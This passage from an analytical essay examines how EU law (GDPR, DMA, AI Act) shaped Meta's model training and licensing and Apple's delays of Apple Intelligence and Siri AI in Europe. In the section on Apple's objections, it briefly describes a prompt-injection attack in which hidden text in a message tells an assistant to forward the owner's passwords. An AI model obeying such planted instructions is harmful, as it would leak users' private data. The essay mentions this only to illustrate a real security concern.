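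The higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia an urgent injunction. On a preliminary examination, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder measure would have worked as well, and that people could object or make their posts private. It also rejected an argument under the DMA, which restricts gatekeepers from combining a person's data across services. In the court's view, putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not combine the data of any particular person. A later court could still reach a different view after a full hearing.

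Llama 4 came out in early April, before either decision, so Meta could still give its old explanation. But the company must have been fairly confident, because it announced nine days later that it would resume training. Meta at first limited Llama 4's image features in its own assistant to English speakers in the US, so an ordinary staged rollout explains some of what Europeans lacked.

The uncertainty over its training plan that Meta complained about in 2024 does not explain why the restriction continued after May 2025, when the DPC and the Cologne court had let the training go ahead. Meta still listed the exclusion in its FAQ in August 2026. The two decisions concerned future training on European posts and did not clear whatever data Llama 4 had already been trained on. Meta may also have seen no point in revising the terms of an ageing model.

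Users elsewhere did not get the main safeguard, and Meta offered Americans no comparable way to object to training on their public posts. Some of the technical measures may have reached users outside Europe, because a model trained once on filtered data can be used everywhere. But filtering European posts would benefit an American user only in that the model would know less about Europeans. A de facto Brussels effect would require Meta to treat American posts the same way, which the DPC had no power to compel.

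### The code of practice

By the summer of 2025 Meta was in dispute with the EU over the AI Act as well. In July the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, and that Europe was on the wrong path. The Commission replied that developers who stayed out would have to demonstrate compliance in other ways and could face closer scrutiny.

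Unlike Meta, most of its large American competitors signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere, a Canadian developer, also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the largest Chinese developers did not sign. It is therefore risky to treat Meta as representative of foreign AI companies, as critics do when they generalise from Llama.

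The refusal was also not a form of withholding, because the Act's duties apply to Meta whether or not it signs, and Meta has continued to offer models in the EU. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for a later model, Muse Spark, states that the company has not signed the code, but the Act still requires Meta to publish that summary.

### The Muse models of 2026

The pattern changed in April 2026, when Meta introduced the Muse family. Meta trained Muse Spark on text, images, video and audio, including public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It gives 8 April as the date the model entered the EU market, and AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the same date for the model's publication, so there was apparently no European delay. In 2024 Meta had been unwilling to license a multimodal model to Europeans while regulators questioned its use of those posts.

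Meta now seems to complete its paperwork early as well. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image is dated 6 July, one day before the model entered the EU market.

Muse Spark was at first a closed model, though, as Constantin noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), so it did not give European developers the rights that the Llama clause had withheld. Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model that can read images, did so in August. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants rights worldwide. European developers therefore waited nearly two years after Llama 3.2 for an openly licensed Meta model of this kind, and the Llama multimodal models themselves never arrived.

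The larger Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a custom licence with "limited commercial terms" and mentions no European exclusion. It also lists Nebius, a Dutch company, among the firms hosting the model. Neither fact is conclusive, because Meta put the Llama exclusion in a separate use policy and a large partner like Nebius could have its own agreement. But Meta has probably dropped the exclusion, since it had already licensed Glimmer to everyone and it would be odd to bring the exclusion back two months later.

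Some European coverage linked Meta's choice of which models to open to the AI Act. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Meta had divided its models along much the same line, publishing Muse Spark Open and keeping its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) also described the strategy as fitting the Act.

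If the Act had caused that division, it would be a considerable Brussels effect, because Meta withheld Muse Wonder's weights from developers everywhere. But the Act imposes the same duties on providers of open and closed models with systemic risk, so it gives Meta no reason to close one. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited safety and capabilities as the reasons for withholding the weights. Glimmer has a better claim to the exemption than Muse Spark Open, which may not qualify because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use.

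European consumers still wait longer for some of Meta's products. The company's personal agent, also called Muse, can book, buy and negotiate for users, as Constantin reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). It launched in the US on 8 September, then in Canada, and in the UK in November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December, 90 days after the US launch.

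Caution about the GDPR could explain the order of launches, since the agent can read people's email and calendars. An ordinary staged launch could also explain it, since British users had to wait too, for about two months. The DMA is a less likely cause, because iTouch.hu reports that Muse is not currently one of the core services the law covers.

GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) describes a setting that lets European users decide whether Meta can use their conversations to improve its models, separately from what the agent may read. If Meta built the setting to satisfy European regulators and also gave it to Americans, that would be a small de facto Brussels effect. But the EU launch may have changed nothing if Americans already had the setting in September.

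## Apple Intelligence in 2024 and Siri AI in 2026

Apple has twice withheld AI features from European iPhones, and both times it blamed the DMA. The first was Apple Intelligence, a set of writing, image and assistant features that reached iPhones in the EU about five months late. The second was Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant, which Apple left out of the EU release of its iPhone software in September 2026. The DMA already applied to Apple when it made both announcements.

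### What Apple would have to open to rivals

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires companies that control a designated operating system to give other developers free access to the hardware and software features their own services use, and that access must work as well as their own. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, lists what an assistant needs from a phone: the gesture that summons it, the content of the screen, the ability to act inside apps, and the AI models that run on the device. Bruegel was writing about Android, where Google reserved this access for its own assistant, Gemini, but a rival to Siri needs the same access on an iPhone.

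Suppose an iPhone owner in Dublin asks an assistant to find a plumber's quote in her messages and accept it. Apple can let Siri read the messages and send the reply, but an ordinary iPhone app cannot read them. If Apple offers this ability in the EU, it must let a competing assistant do the same, provided the owner agrees.

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) claims that regulators want any AI system to have nearly unlimited access to a phone, including the power to make purchases and act in any app without the user's continuing control. Apple says this would endanger private data. It also points out that attackers can hijack AI systems. A message from a plumber, for example, might contain hidden text instructing the assistant to forward the owner's passwords, and a badly protected assistant might do it. Siri AI could have the same weakness, but Apple can fix it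 only in its own product.

According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, the law lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its system with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified. So Apple and the Commission disagree mainly about which safeguards Apple may impose and about whether rivals must get access on the day Siri AI launches.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) describes the Commission's July 2026 decision on Android, which requires Google to open twelve features to competing assistants. Five of the twelve are restricted, and Google may use a certification scheme to decide who gets those five. The decision therefore requires much less than unlimited access for anybody. But Apple complained in June, when only a stricter draft existed, and the decision does not bind Apple.

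### The first delay

On 21 June 2024 Apple said it would not release three features in the EU that year: Apple Intelligence; iPhone Mirroring, which lets people see and operate their iPhone from a Mac; and an improved form of SharePlay screen sharing, which lets someone on a video call draw on or control another person's screen. Apple said the DMA's interoperability requirements could force it to weaken the security of its products.

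Within a week, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called Apple's decision a "stunning" open declaration that this was "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already". She argued that if Apple would deploy AI only where it did not have to let rivals compete, it must know that its design excluded them. This doesn't quite follow, since a company could also withhold a product because it found the duty unclear or unsafe. But Vestager was right that Apple had named a competition rule as the obstacle.

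Apple Intelligence launched in the US on 28 October 2024 and reached iPhones and iPads in the EU on 31 March 2025, with iOS 18.4. The five-month gap overstates what many Europeans lost, because the features worked only in English until the same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish. A German speaker in Munich got Apple Intelligence in German on the same day as one in Zurich, outside the EU. People in Ireland, and anyone else in the EU happy to use it in English, did wait because of where they lived.

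Apple does not seem to have changed anything to make the release possible. It announced no new access for rival assistants and no European version of the features. SCL's *European Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) reported, a week before the launch, that the Commission had adopted two decisions on Apple's interoperability duty that March, but these do not seem to explain the release. One concerned devices such as watches and headphones, and the other concerned how Apple handles developers' requests. Apple had also announced the April timetable in October 2024, before the Commission consulted anyone on its draft measures.

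A more likely explanation is that Apple shipped less than it had advertised. In June 2024 it showed a Siri that could draw on personal information and take actions across apps, but in March 2025 it postponed that version worldwide. The European release consisted mostly of tools for rewriting text, making images and summarising notifications, along with a link to ChatGPT. These gave competitors much less to demand access to. If this is right, the 2025 release didn't settle the dispute over assistants, because it did not yet include the part most likely to cause a dispute.

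iPhone Mirroring fared worse. In September 2025, a year after launching it elsewhere, Apple still listed it among the features missing from the EU, saying it had found no secure way to offer the same connection to other companies' devices. SharePlay screen sharing was not on that list, though this alone doesn't prove that Europeans had received every part of it.

Apple did eventually release another feature on the list in the EU. It launched live translation through its AirPods earphones elsewhere in September 2025 and in the EU that December. It attributed the three-month delay to engineering work needed to comply with the DMA. So Apple can sometimes do that work and release the product, at least when the feature is fairly small.

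### Siri AI and the Trusted System Agent

Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and announced the same day that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it. Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no timeline this time. Europeans would miss all of its features, including an app for returning to old conversations, new writing tools, and a Siri mode in the camera. EU developers would also be unable to test Siri AI features in their iPhone apps.

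Apple said it had offered a solution called the Trusted System Agent, a layer of software between the data on the phone and another company's AI model. In the plumber example, a rival assistant might use the agent to find the quote and send the reply, without ever receiving the whole message history. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and then phase in the agent over 18 months. Apple said the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

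Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that nothing in the DMA barred the product and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit. Il Sole 24 Ore also quoted him as saying that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

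Both sides agree that Apple wanted to release Siri AI before rivals had equivalent access, which Apple called a gradual rollout and the Commission called an exemption. The Commission is correct that the DMA doesn't prohibit new assistants, but the DMA does prohibit launching one on the terms Apple wanted. In 18 months, which is a long time in this market, an assistant with sole access to people's messages and apps could become a habit that competitors find hard to break. The DMA is meant to prevent that kind of advantage.

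Apple and the Commission disagree about how detailed Apple's proposal was. Gruber (2026), an American blogger who writes mostly about Apple, quotes a Financial Times report that the company first proposed the agent in November 2025 and had not begun to build it because it wanted assurances first. A Commission official told the newspaper that there had been limited contact about the idea and no concrete proposal, whereas Apple had said at a press briefing that the proposal was detailed. According to Gruber, Apple sent a team with engineers to Brussels to ask whether the design would comply, and officials answered, in effect, that Apple should build it and then they would consult its competitors. Gruber is openly hostile to the Commission's policy, but Apple did risk spending up to two years on software for one region and then learning that it did not comply.

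Tim Cook, Apple's outgoing chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, discussed the matter by video on 30 June. Both sides called the talks constructive, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, found no sign that they had agreed on much. In August, Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, drew attention to a question-and-answer page on which the European Commission says that an exemption of 18 months or more would be illegal and might entrench Apple in the emerging AI sector. The Commission also says there that it will keep talking to Apple.

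Apple released its new operating systems on 14 September without resolving the dispute. Three weeks later Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) described the negotiations as stalled. On 26 October AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reported that Siri AI now worked in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, but still not for EU users. The mood may have improved since, as mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) called the situation "optimistic" in its headline on 2 November. By early December Apple had still not announced a release date for European iPhones and iPads.

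### Why Macs were different

Apple did announce Siri AI for Macs and the Vision Pro headset in the EU. This is the most useful evidence about which law was responsible, because the only Apple services the Commission has designated under the DMA are the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS.

| Apple system | Designated under the DMA? | Siri AI announced for the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| iOS (iPhone) | Yes | No |
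| iPadOS (iPad) | Yes | No |
| macOS (Mac) | No | Yes |
| visionOS (Vision Pro) | No | Yes |
| watchOS (Apple Watch) | No | No, because it needs an iPhone with Siri AI |

The GDPR and the AI Act apply to all five. If Apple's difficulty had been with how Siri AI uses personal data, or with a duty attached to the underlying model, it would have had the same difficulty on a Mac. Apple also withheld Siri AI on the iPad, which helps to rule out a general preference for launching on computers first. The list of excluded countries also suggests that data protection law was not the cause. Apple defined the EU as its 27 member states, so the exclusion did not cover the UK, which has a near-copy of the GDPR.

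A similar split appeared in 2024, when EU Mac owners could use Apple Intelligence in American English from October but iPhone owners had to wait until the following March. iPhone Mirroring is an exception, since Europeans can't use it even from a Mac. The feature connects to an iPhone, and the duty applies to the iPhone's operating system.

So the DMA was very probably the legal cause, as Apple says, but the comparison weakens Apple's explanation of why the DMA is dangerous. A Mac owner can already install software from almost anywhere and let it read files and control other apps, and Apple considers the Mac safe enough for Siri AI. Apple might answer that people carry more sensitive information on their phones and that Macs suffer more from malware. Craig Federighi, its head of software, said in court in 2021 that the amount of malware on the Mac was unacceptable. That is a good reason to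 want tighter rules on a phone, but it also means that Apple accepts on the Mac some of the risk it calls intolerable on the phone.

Chen (2026), in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, reported that users in China, like those in Europe, would have to wait. The DMA does not apply in China, which has its own approval system for public generative AI services and where foreign companies generally need local partners to offer them. The delay in such a large market shows that Apple will hold back an assistant for reasons other than European competition law.

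### The charging port and the app stores

Apple doesn't always respond to EU law by holding products back. An EU directive adopted in 2022 required new phones to charge through a USB-C port from the end of 2024. Apple had opposed the rule, which meant giving up its own Lightning connector on the iPhone. It then moved to USB-C worldwide with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline.

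Keeping Lightning outside Europe would have meant making two designs of the same phone, with separate parts, stocks, cables and accessories. Apple had little to gain from this beyond the fees it collected from makers of Lightning accessories. Most customers elsewhere did not mind USB-C, and many already used it to charge their Macs and iPads. In the terms of Siegmann and Anderljung's model, maintaining two products would have cost a lot and a non-European version would have added little profit. The result was a de facto Brussels effect, though Apple might have eventually switched without the directive.

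Hardware can vary by region. Apple already sold iPhones without a physical SIM card slot in the US while keeping the slot in Europe. It could have varied the port too, but had no good commercial reason to.

The DMA requires Apple to let people install apps from outside its own store, and in March 2024 Apple allowed this on iPhones in the EU only. Running a separate EU version was cheap because it differed from the version used elsewhere mainly in software that checked where the user was and where the account was registered. It was also very profitable, because Apple charges many developers up to 30% of digital sales through its App Store, and opening every iPhone to competing stores would have put a lot of money at risk.

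In December 2025, Apple allowed outside app stores in Japan too, to comply with a Japanese law. That may be a de jure effect to the extent that Japan's legislators borrowed from the DMA, but it isn't a de facto one, because Apple waited until local law required the change.

The Trusted System Agent would resemble the app stores far more than the charging port. It is software, and Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026) describes Apple's proposed solution as specific to the EU. Building it could be expensive, but restricting it to Europe afterward would cost little. Apple would have a strong reason to restrict it if it regarded exclusive access to the iPhone as an advantage for Siri. Americans choosing between assistants would then be no better off even if the European launch succeeded, which fits the 2022 expectation that the DMA would have little de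 facto effect.

### Caution or bargaining

Apple says it would like to sell Siri AI in Europe but can't do so safely. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Mark Gurman of Bloomberg sees the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. There is good evidence for some bargaining. Apple announced the absence prominently, blamed it on an "extreme interpretation" of the law by regulators it named, and had called for the DMA's repeal the year before. It was also contesting that interpretation in a case about Google's Android. In May 2026, it filed a long response to the draft measures in that case, accusing the Commission of several legal errors, including extending interoperability to uses that the gatekeeper does not pursue with its own services.

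The pressure worked, at least on the public. According to the Financial Times report that Gruber quotes, consumers sent hundreds of emails blaming Brussels, and a Commission spokesperson received abuse and death threats. Markeviciute (2026) wrote that Siri AI had turned the DMA from a specialists' debate into a consumer issue. That public attention is useful to a company asking for the law to change, whether or not the company planned it.

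Apple also withheld more than its argument seems to require. An app that stores old conversations doesn't need to read a person's messages or operate other apps, and competitors already offer such apps on the iPhone. mobiFlip likewise argues that Apple could have launched in Europe without some of the extras. It calls Apple's stated reason a pretext and suspects that Siri AI wasn't finished. Missing languages might explain a delay in Germany but not in Ireland, and if the product was unfinished, it is hard to explain why Apple released it on European Macs. The criticism that Apple withheld too much is stronger. Separating the harmless parts from the rest may have been awkward, but Apple has not shown that it had to withhold all of them.

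An earlier reversal is another reason for doubt. In February 2024 Apple said it would remove web apps from the home screens of European iPhones because the DMA's rules on browsers would otherwise require a new security architecture. Two weeks later, after discussions with the European Commission, it decided to keep them. The Commission says the law had never required the removal. Apple did not have to build the new architecture either, because it kept web apps on its own browser engine. Both sides could therefore accept an arrangement that Apple had implied was impossible.

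Still, bargaining doesn't fully explain Apple's decision. Apple had already received a €500 million fine under the DMA in 2025, and another could be far larger. Hijacked assistants are also a real security problem. Google took the risk of putting Gemini on European phones first, and the Commission responded with instructions that carry no fine in themselves. This suggests Apple could have launched and negotiated afterwards, but it had less reason to expect leniency after openly telling the Commission that its product would not yet comply.

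The July decision on Android gives Apple a reasonably specific idea of what the Commission would accept, including certification for sensitive features. If Apple had started building the agent then, it would finish in early 2028 by its own 18-month estimate. In October, Gurman's best case was a European launch around March 2027. A launch that early would mean either that the Commission had let Apple open access in stages after all, or that Apple needed much less time than it had claimed.
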